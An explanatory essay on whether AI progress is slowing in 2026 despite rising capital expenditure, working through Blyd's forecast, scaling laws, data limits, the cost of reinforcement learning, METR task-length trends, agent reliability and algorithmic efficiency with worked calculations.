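# Whether AI progress is slowing despite rising capital expenditure in 2026

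## The January 2026 forecast and four meanings of "slowing"

In January 2026 Raymond Blyd, a legal-technology market analyst, suggested that AI progress might slow during the year even as companies spent more on AI. At the time, investors and AI researchers were debating whether the very large sums going into data centres and chips were still improving AI as quickly as before.

Blyd's forecast appeared in *Artificial Lawyer Predictions 2026 – Part 2*, a collection that the legal-technology news site Artificial Lawyer published on 12 January. The site asked every contributor what would definitely happen in legal AI in 2026, what might happen, and what definitely would not. Legal AI here means any AI that lawyers use for legal work, whether a general chatbot or a product built for them. Blyd made three linked claims about what might happen. The first, headed "AI progress slows", reads: "Despite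 increased capital expenditure on AI, we'll witness fewer AI breakthroughs." Second, he still expected adoption by legal teams to grow "exponentially", with corporate legal departments guiding safe use across their companies and law firms building their own systems. Third, he expected the fear of missing out to fade, with announcements of new revenue growth becoming less frequent as growth cooled and customers taking more time to shop around.

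Blyd did not define a breakthrough or set a threshold for "fewer", so a drop from twenty in 2025 to nineteen in 2026 could count, and readers with different lists of breakthroughs could disagree about whether he was right. "Exponentially" is also vague, since growth of 5% a year is exponential. He was more confident about the predictions on his "definitely" list, which were that vendors would work on unglamorous infrastructure such as evaluation and governance, that investors would back both market leaders and experimental ventures, and that more legal software companies would quietly fold because legal AI demands almost constant fundraising. He listed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, among the things that would not happen. One other contributor, Ned Gannon of the software company Coheso, was certain that the pace of innovation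 would not slow.

Blyd had founded Legalcomplex, a site that tracked funding in legal technology, and Sabaio, an AI system that ran on a customer's own machines. In *Raymond Blyd Calls It Quits on Legalcomplex + Sabaio*, Blyd (2025) explained that he planned to wind both down because the economics of Sabaio did not work. Every 100 users needed at least one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, along with cooling, electricity and scarce expertise. He remarked that everyone would eventually have to recover their initial investment, and asked when that would happen. His experience is much weaker evidence about how fast AI models improve than about what they cost to run.

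### Building and paying for a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Much of the money behind such models is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. The chips provide compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in operations. Some developers train on their own hardware, but they often rent chips from other companies. The capex then appears in the owner's accounts, and the developer records the rent as a running cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

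Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The researcher does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and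 averages the results. If a model gave the correct tokens in a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, about 1.5. A perfect predictor would score zero. The loss measures only prediction, so researchers need separate tests to measure how well a model performs tasks.

Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. A third layer, the software that connects the model to files and tools, lets it apply that knowledge.

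Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes compute. Inference compute has become more important because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems but raises the cost of each answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pretraining. Someone who tracked only model size could therefore have seen a slowdown while ability kept rising.

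Better methods add to what the hardware provides. Algorithmic efficiency is the term for how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

A developer with three times the chips and methods that need half the compute has six times the effective compute. Effective compute can therefore grow while spending stays flat. Spending can also rise for a time without increasing effective compute, because an average AI data centre takes roughly two years to build, as David Cahn notes in *AI in 2026*. Much of what companies spend in one year cannot affect the models released that year.

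### What "slowing" can mean

People who say AI progress is slowing may mean that capabilities are improving by less each year, that each dollar buys less capability, that notable breakthroughs are becoming rarer, or that economic benefits are lagging behind capabilities. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Judging whether ability rises by less each year requires a scale for ability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. On that index, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 in March 2026, a gain of about 12 points in eleven months. A smaller gain over the next eleven months would indicate a slowdown. The choice of scale matters, however. The evaluation organisation METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time,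 that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. If that length doubles every year, from one hour to two and then to four, the growth rate is constant but the number of hours gained increases each year. Percentage scores on a benchmark can mislead in a similar way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that his forecasts were too low partly because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%.

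Ability per dollar is a different quantity, and it can fall while ability speeds up. Take an invented industry whose spending triples from one year to the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Ability gained on an index | 10 points | 15 points |
| Ability gained per $10 billion | 1 point | 0.5 points |

Ability rose 50% faster in the second year, so anyone using the models would have noticed an acceleration, though an investor would have noticed that each dollar produced half as much improvement. Keeping the yield constant would have required a gain of 30 points in the second year, but the gain was 15. That was only five points more than in the first year, for an additional $200 billion, or a quarter of a point per $10 billion.

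The calculation is sensitive to timing. Suppose that half of the $300 billion went into data centres that open only in the third year, while everything bought in the first year was already in use. Then only $150 billion was behind the second year's 15 points, and the yield was again one point per $10 billion, with no decline. Dividing a year's progress by the same year's capex therefore tends to understate what the money achieves during a period of fast construction. It also counts spending on serving customers as spending on improving models, since the chips that train models can also run them.

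Breakthroughs are harder to count than spending, partly because the word can refer to a new technique, such as training models to reason at length, or to something a model achieves, such as the gold-medal standard that AI systems reached on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Blyd did not say which he meant. Expectations also shift, so a result that would have made headlines one year may seem routine the next. And models can improve steadily without breakthroughs. Raschka calls progress in pretraining real but "boring", and gives the example of deciding how much programming code to put in the training mix. Yet *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

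Blyd's forecast is somewhat ambiguous. His sentence is about breakthroughs, but the heading above it is about progress, and the phrase "despite increased capital expenditure" suggests returns on spending. The most literal reading is that notable breakthroughs would become rarer. Evidence about AI's abilities or returns is only indirectly relevant to that reading.

The economic benefit can lag for reasons that have little to do with the models. Firms have to buy the tools, check their output and reorganise work around them. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found that most forecasters had expected the models' abilities to grow more slowly than they did. He and most of the forecasters had correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

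### Two general forecasts from the same weeks

Cahn's essay appeared in December 2025 on the website of Sequoia, a venture capital firm. He predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for data centres and for AGI, while adoption continued what he called its relentless rise. His forecast resembles Blyd's, but Blyd supposed that companies would spend the money and get fewer breakthroughs, while Cahn doubted that they could turn the money into working capacity on schedule. The chip manufacturer TSMC had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capex by only 10%, a mismatch that the analyst Ben Thompson had named the "TSMC Brake". Generators, cooling units and skilled construction workers could also run short, and Cahn noted that a delay in any input could push back a whole site. He suggested that one sign of delays would be large cloud companies storing new AI chips in warehouses because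 they had no finished building to put them in.

The delay to AGI that Cahn predicted was different because it was a change of opinion about a distant goal. He observed that prominent people in Silicon Valley had moved their expected dates from around 2027 into the 2030s, and predicted that this view would spread. Models may still improve quickly in the meantime. The optimistic half of his forecast was about adoption, and his firm, Sequoia, had a stake in it because it invests in the kind of start-up whose growth he was predicting. He conceded that AI revenue, at tens of billions of dollars a year, was small compared with the trillions in investment planned over five years, and that large companies were struggling to implement AI themselves.

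The newsletter Understanding AI made its forecasts easier to test. Each entry in its *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, published at the end of 2025, has a confidence level, and many include a specific number. Timothy B. Lee, who writes for the newsletter, gave a 75% chance that capex at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would exceed $500 billion in 2026, after more than $400 billion in 2025. He was 90% confident that real US GDP in the third quarter would be no more than 3.5% above its level a year earlier. He reasoned that an economy on the verge of an AI-driven take-off should show unusual growth by then, which he did not expect. The newsletter's writers generally expected models to keep improving rapidly, with the economic benefits lagging behind.

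The most useful prediction in the January 2026 forecast for judging a slowdown came from Kai Williams, who gave a 55% chance that AI models would be able to complete 20-hour software tasks, at a 50% success rate, by the end of 2026. The best model measured by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, managed tasks of nearly five hours, so the prediction required about two doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR had originally found, models would reach 20 hours in January 2027, just too late, while at the five-month doubling time seen during 2025 they would get there in September 2026. Williams was in effect predicting that the faster trend would hold, but he put the odds only slightly above even because he worried that both pretraining and reinforcement learning had shown diminishing returns.

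Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, made a similar forecast on 14 January, with a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought it much too conservative because METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that frontier models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although they remained weaker than people on work that calls for judgment.

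## The case that more spending now buys less progress

By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Those who argue that progress is slowing usually accept that the gains were real, but say that each one cost far more than the one before and that companies kept up the pace only by multiplying their spending. If they are right, progress will slow once budgets stop multiplying, and perhaps earlier if developers run out of text to train on.

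### Scaling laws

The main support for this view comes from the same research that persuaded companies to build very large models. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that pretraining loss fell in a regular way as compute grew. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. For compute, theirs was approximately

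L = k × C^−0.05

where L is the loss, C is compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by a number x for which x^0.05 equals 2. That number is 2^20, or about a million. At constant prices, a developer whose last training run cost $100 million would need about $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

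Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same 11%, so a developer that can keep multiplying its compute will see steady progress, but each step costs more than the last. Starting from a $10 million training run, the first 11% costs an extra $90 million and the second an extra $900 million. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If one developer's training compute grew that fast, the formula predicts that its loss would fall by about 6% a year. If its compute stopped growing, its loss would stop falling unless its methods improved.

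Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text. It is above zero because people can continue most sentences in several ways, and no model can know which one the writer chose.
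- A and B are constants that set the size of the penalties for a finite model and finite data.
- α and β are exponents that set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

The researchers fitted the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. They concluded that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the training text in about equal proportion, and they tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies their formula to Chinchilla and three larger models, with each tenfold increase in compute split equally between parameters and text.

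| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Penalty for finite size (A/N^α) | Penalty for finite data (B/D^β) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

A thousand times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only 8%. Returns diminish faster than under Kaplan's formula because E does not shrink as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller percentage than the last.

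These formulas are good evidence that scaling becomes expensive, but much weaker evidence about how useful the resulting models will be, so a slowdown in AI doesn't necessarily follow. A small fall in loss can matter a great deal on a long task, where errors at each step compound. The constants in the formulas also reflect the data and training methods of their time, so a developer with better methods can reach a lower loss without buying more chips.

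### A predicted ceiling on a benchmark

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) tried to convert loss into ability, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. He drew an S-shaped curve of test score against training compute through the results of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, to which he assigned about 10^24 and 10^25 operations respectively. He set how quickly the curve bends with the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula, and varied it by 25% either way to show the uncertainty.

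Shukla's curve reaches 90%, which he treats as a rough stand-in for AGI, at about 10^25 operations and flattens out near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 operations, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. His summary figure of 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase describes only the far end of the curve. He concluded that scale alone would not lead to AGI and that companies should focus on using their existing models better.

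Two models are very little evidence for a curve, and the compute figures for both are doubtful. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times Shukla's figure. Anthropic has not published the compute behind Claude 4.1. Shukla reported that other families of curve converged at high compute, but curves that pass through the same two points and level off below 100% tend to do that.

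Shukla also seems to have misapplied the exponent. In Hoffmann's formula, 0.34 describes how loss responds to the number of parameters. He uses it for compute, which a developer has to divide between parameters and data. The exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15. With that value, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor E, whereas an exponent of 0.34 would remove 54%. With the smaller exponent, scores would rise more slowly at first and keep rising for longer.

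A more basic difficulty is that a test score cannot go above 100%. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's wrong answers. Its score would rise from 80% to 90%, then to 95% and 97.5%. The gains would shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, although the model was becoming more reliable at a constant rate. Faulty answer keys can also lower the highest achievable score below 100%.

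Shukla's numbers are consistent with this reading. If gains start at a rate of 12 points per tenfold increase and shrink by his factor of 3.6 each time, they add up to about nine more points, which would take the score from 90% to about 99%, above his stated ceiling. The share of wrong answers would fall by about two-thirds with the first tenfold increase, from about 10% to 3.2%, and by more than half with the second, to 1.4%. An investor who looked only at the score would see vanishing returns, even though people checking the answers would find far fewer errors.

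Shukla predicted that the next generation of models would be only marginally better at a drastically higher cost. That may well be true on tests with a maximum score, where models already near the top can't show a large gain. But on METR's measure of task length, the best models improved several-fold over the following year. This improvement is consistent with his narrower claim about scale, because he expected further progress from post-training, better model designs and longer reasoning. However, it counts against his advice to businesses to work on deployment and pay little attention to which model they used.

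### The supply of text

Hoffmann's formula shows why researchers worry about data. If the amount of training data, D, stops growing, the penalty B/D^β stops shrinking, however large the model becomes. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. With 30 trillion, the penalty is about 0.07, and under the formula a developer that could find no more text would never get its loss below about 1.76, even with unlimited chips. Additional spending on larger models would then reduce the loss by less and less.

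According to Stanford HAI, prominent AI researchers have claimed that developers have already used up the available high-quality human text, a situation known as "peak data". The institute also cites Epoch AI projections that, under certain assumptions, the text will run out between 2026 and 2032, a range too wide to establish whether the limit already matters.

The obvious substitute for scarce real data is synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate. Earlier research found that replacing real data with synthetic data could make a model's performance collapse, and later work found that keeping some real data prevented this. The institute concluded in 2026 that there was still no definitive evidence that synthetic data could fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes made large-scale training five to ten times faster, but the finished models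 did not outperform those trained on real data. Purely synthetic training worked best for small models or narrow tasks such as classification and code generation. SynthLLM, a family of models trained entirely on synthetic data, did well but trailed the leading models on major benchmarks.

Developers can also get more out of the text they have by reusing it and selecting it carefully. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as the same amount of new text. If four passes count as four times the data, the data penalty falls by about a third. As an example of careful selection, Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute attributes this result to removing duplicates and poor material and curating what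 remained.

The data argument is therefore better at explaining why pretraining had to change than at predicting that it would stall. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, which suggests that pretraining had not reached a hard limit by then, at least at OpenAI.

### The price of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

As pretraining became more expensive, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason for longer before they answer. These two methods produced much of the improvement since the beginning of 2025, but Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI, argues that both are expensive ways to make progress.

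In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much a model can learn from the same amount of computation in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model predicts every token and then learns what the correct token was. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. A task that takes an AI agent hours may involve millions of tokens for that one bit. Ord estimates that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

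That is an upper limit on the amount of information and does not measure its value. A model may learn more that is useful from solving one difficult programming problem than from predicting thousands of ordinary words. This objection applies less to Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), because it looks at results. Using charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, he found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning per answer took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He combined this with estimates of how inference trades off against training, and concluded that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would give about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

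Developers could afford increases of that size at first because they started from almost nothing. Suppose that pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $100,000:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100.1 million | |
| $1 million | $101 million | 1% |
| $10 million | $110 million | 9% |
| $100 million | $200 million | 82% |
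| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 450% |

The first two tenfold increases barely change the cost, the third nearly doubles it, and the fourth multiplies it by more than five. Ord thinks that by October 2025 frontier developers had largely used up the cheap increases. If so, the gains of 2025 would be a poor guide to later years, because they came from a method that was going from negligible to substantial use.

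A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. If a $100 million training run supports ten billion answers, training adds one cent to each. Reasoning that costs ten cents per answer adds $1 billion over the same ten billion answers. Customers may accept the extra ten cents for difficult legal research and refuse it for sorting email, so a model's best benchmark result can overstate the ability that people will pay to use.

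Ord's figures for reinforcement learning come from a few charts about one company's early reasoning models, so developers with better training methods might get considerably more for their money. His accounting is more robust than his estimate of the rate of return, because whatever that rate is, tenfold increases become much harder to afford once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget. His argument is about the cost of further gains, so it would hold even if ability kept rising quickly while companies were willing to pay.

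### The debate over a "wall" from 2024 to 2026

Many of these arguments became prominent in November 2024. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* recounts how The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. The reports mattered because the industry had generally expected that making models larger would keep improving them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known proponents of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again".

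*Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, published by Hürriyet Daily News that month, shows how far opinions diverged. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called the idea that language models would scale into AGI a fantasy. Scott Stevenson, chief executive of the legal AI company Spellbook, thought that some laboratories had relied too heavily on feeding their models more language. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall", without explanation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the trend pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. Altman and Amodei were both raising money on the expectation of further progress, and Stevenson's company sold a product built on other companies' models.

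The reports of trouble with pretraining appear to have been well founded, but they were a poor guide to what models could do two years later. Many people in the industry were already saying that longer reasoning would replace model size as the main source of improvement. It largely did, and the sceptics came to rely more on arguments like Ord's about how much longer reasoning would cost.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm* summarises his view that a hundredfold increase in compute might make some difference but would not transform what AI can do without new ideas. He was particularly concerned that models generalise much worse than people do, so a model with excellent test results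 can still make elementary mistakes in ordinary use.

Soon after the interview, which people often cite as evidence of a coming plateau, Sutskever wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He also had reason to believe that ideas would matter more than computing budgets, because he was running Safe Superintelligence, a research company with far less money than OpenAI or Google. His argument supports Blyd's forecast only if "breakthrough" means a fundamentally new method, since he expected existing methods to keep producing better models.

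Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made a related case in *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* recounts that she tracked two years of entries on a public leaderboard for openly available models and found that small models increasingly outperformed much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. In Hoffmann's formula, the penalty for finite size is about 0.17 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger, so the smaller one must have compensated with more or better training data, or with better methods. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans simply to build the largest model, but it is weak evidence of slower progress, because getting a better result from a model less than a twentieth of the size is itself progress.

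Stanford HAI also reported a figure that resembles Blyd's forecast. In 2025, the number of notable new models in Epoch AI's database fell from 98 to 95 while computing capacity kept growing. Epoch's staff choose the entries by hand, partly based on citations and historical significance, and often add older models later, so a difference of three means little. Stanford HAI itself viewed the year quite differently, and its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) introduces the findings by stating that AI's capabilities "are advancing quickly".

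The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, reported on 10 November 2026 that scaling faces limits. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the 12-person panel, which included Hooker. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that the chief advances in generative AI over the previous five years came from building systems with ever more compute and data, and that this approach is running into constraints on both. The panel thinks the frontier is therefore moving towards reasoning and inference compute.

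Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, describes the two constraints more concretely: good new data is becoming scarce, and the computing power behind frontier models has become too expensive. The panel thinks further progress will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. These are reasons to expect a change in how developers make progress. None of the panel's 12 conclusions reports a measured decline in the ability gained per dollar or per unit of compute. In the last one, the panel instead calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues.

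Wooldridge's panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the outline of Wooldridge's 18 November talk, includes the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. The panel's conclusion about data and compute carries weight because its members know the field well, but experts of similar standing were too pessimistic about the same subject five years earlier.

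The panel's economic findings support the slowdown case more directly. It concluded that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, was propping up parts of the US economy and was raising fears of a financial bubble. Nvidia alone made up more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. Yet the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no sign of its economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

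Models can improve rapidly while investors earn poor returns, but poor returns could slow future progress. If each further step requires several times as much money as the last, as the scaling laws imply, developers will soon depend on investors who expect to be repaid. Those investors may stop paying for larger training runs while the runs are still producing better models.

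## The case that progress is holding or speeding up

People who expect progress to continue usually accept that each further cut in pretraining loss takes more compute than the last, but they doubt that either loss or compute is the right measure of progress. A small improvement in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible, and better methods get more performance from each chip. When one way of using compute stops producing gains, developers can switch to another.

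### Reliability and the length of tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking many actions in a row. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n. To find the length of task it completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

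n × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Each doubling of task length requires halving the error rate, so task length can grow exponentially while scores on short questions, already close to 100%, barely move.

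*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the apparent slowdown may be an illusion. The researchers tested how many steps models could carry out by giving each one a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. Nearly all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, which implies an average accuracy below about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, its chance would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that had done just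 as well on the first.

In a second test, the researchers let leading models reason before answering and measured how many addition steps each could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. The two would score 99.99% and 99.81% on a test of single steps, which most readers would regard as a tie. Adding numbers is far simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several sound plans. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long projects.

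The main objection is that errors in real work tend to cluster and don't always make the task fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error.

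The formula already treats an agent's first error as fatal, so later errors make no difference to it, and the clustering of errors weakens the argument less than it might seem. Recovery from errors matters more, and it lengthens the tasks an agent can complete. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right repaired 30% of its errors, only 0.7% of its steps would be fatal, and it would have an even chance of completing a task of 99 steps instead of 69. If it repaired 90% of its errors, that length would rise to 693 steps, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs none of its errors.

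Agents seem to have plenty of room to get better at recovering from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several attempts by the same agent. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, which removed almost half of the failures, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the programming test SWE-bench.

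A more serious problem is that steps can become harder when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two openly available reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A developer who raises accuracy from 99% to 99.9% on short tasks may therefore get much less than a tenfold increase in the length of task the model can complete.

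METR's data on real tasks cannot establish how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He later withdrew the idea, and his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis in which the risk falls as the agent proceeds. Zhao proved that a constant risk within each task could produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks have a 5% risk per step and half have a 0.1% risk, the average risk starts at about 2.6%. After 100 steps, almost all the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 0.13%, even though the risk per step in each task has not changed.

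Even if the formula were exactly right, it would not show that the spending is worthwhile. Halving the error rate would double the length of task a model can complete, so the length gained per dollar would rise only if each halving cost less than twice as much as the one before. It could cost far more. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible part of the loss in Hoffmann's formula, halving them would take about 90 times the compute. METR found that task lengths doubled every five to seven months, and developers did not increase compute by anywhere near 90 times in each such period. Either errors fall much faster than loss does, or most of the improvement came from better methods.

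### Better methods as a multiplier

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to estimate because developers change their methods and their compute at the same time. Researchers have to work out how much a model would have improved from the extra compute alone, and they credit the rest to methods, which include better training data as well as better algorithms.

Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks to put models of different generations on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave each model a single ability estimate.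 Epoch AI uses the same approach, with a different scale, for its Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They then related ability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is ability, F is training compute, k is the ability gained as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year's better methods were worth as much as multiplying compute by

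e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed to reach a given ability was therefore falling about sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six from a 2024 study.

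The sixfold figure would make a large difference to what a bigger budget achieves. Take a developer that triples its compute in a year, at constant prices, by raising the cost of a training run from $100 million to $300 million:

| Change over the year | Effective compute | Ability gained on Ho's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute triples, methods stay the same | 3 times | 0.18 |
| Compute stays flat, methods improve sixfold | 6 times | 0.30 |
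| Both | 18 times | 0.49 |

The last result would have cost $1.8 billion with the old methods. If the developer froze its budget, it would still get about 60% of the improvement, so a pause in spending growth would slow progress but not stop it.

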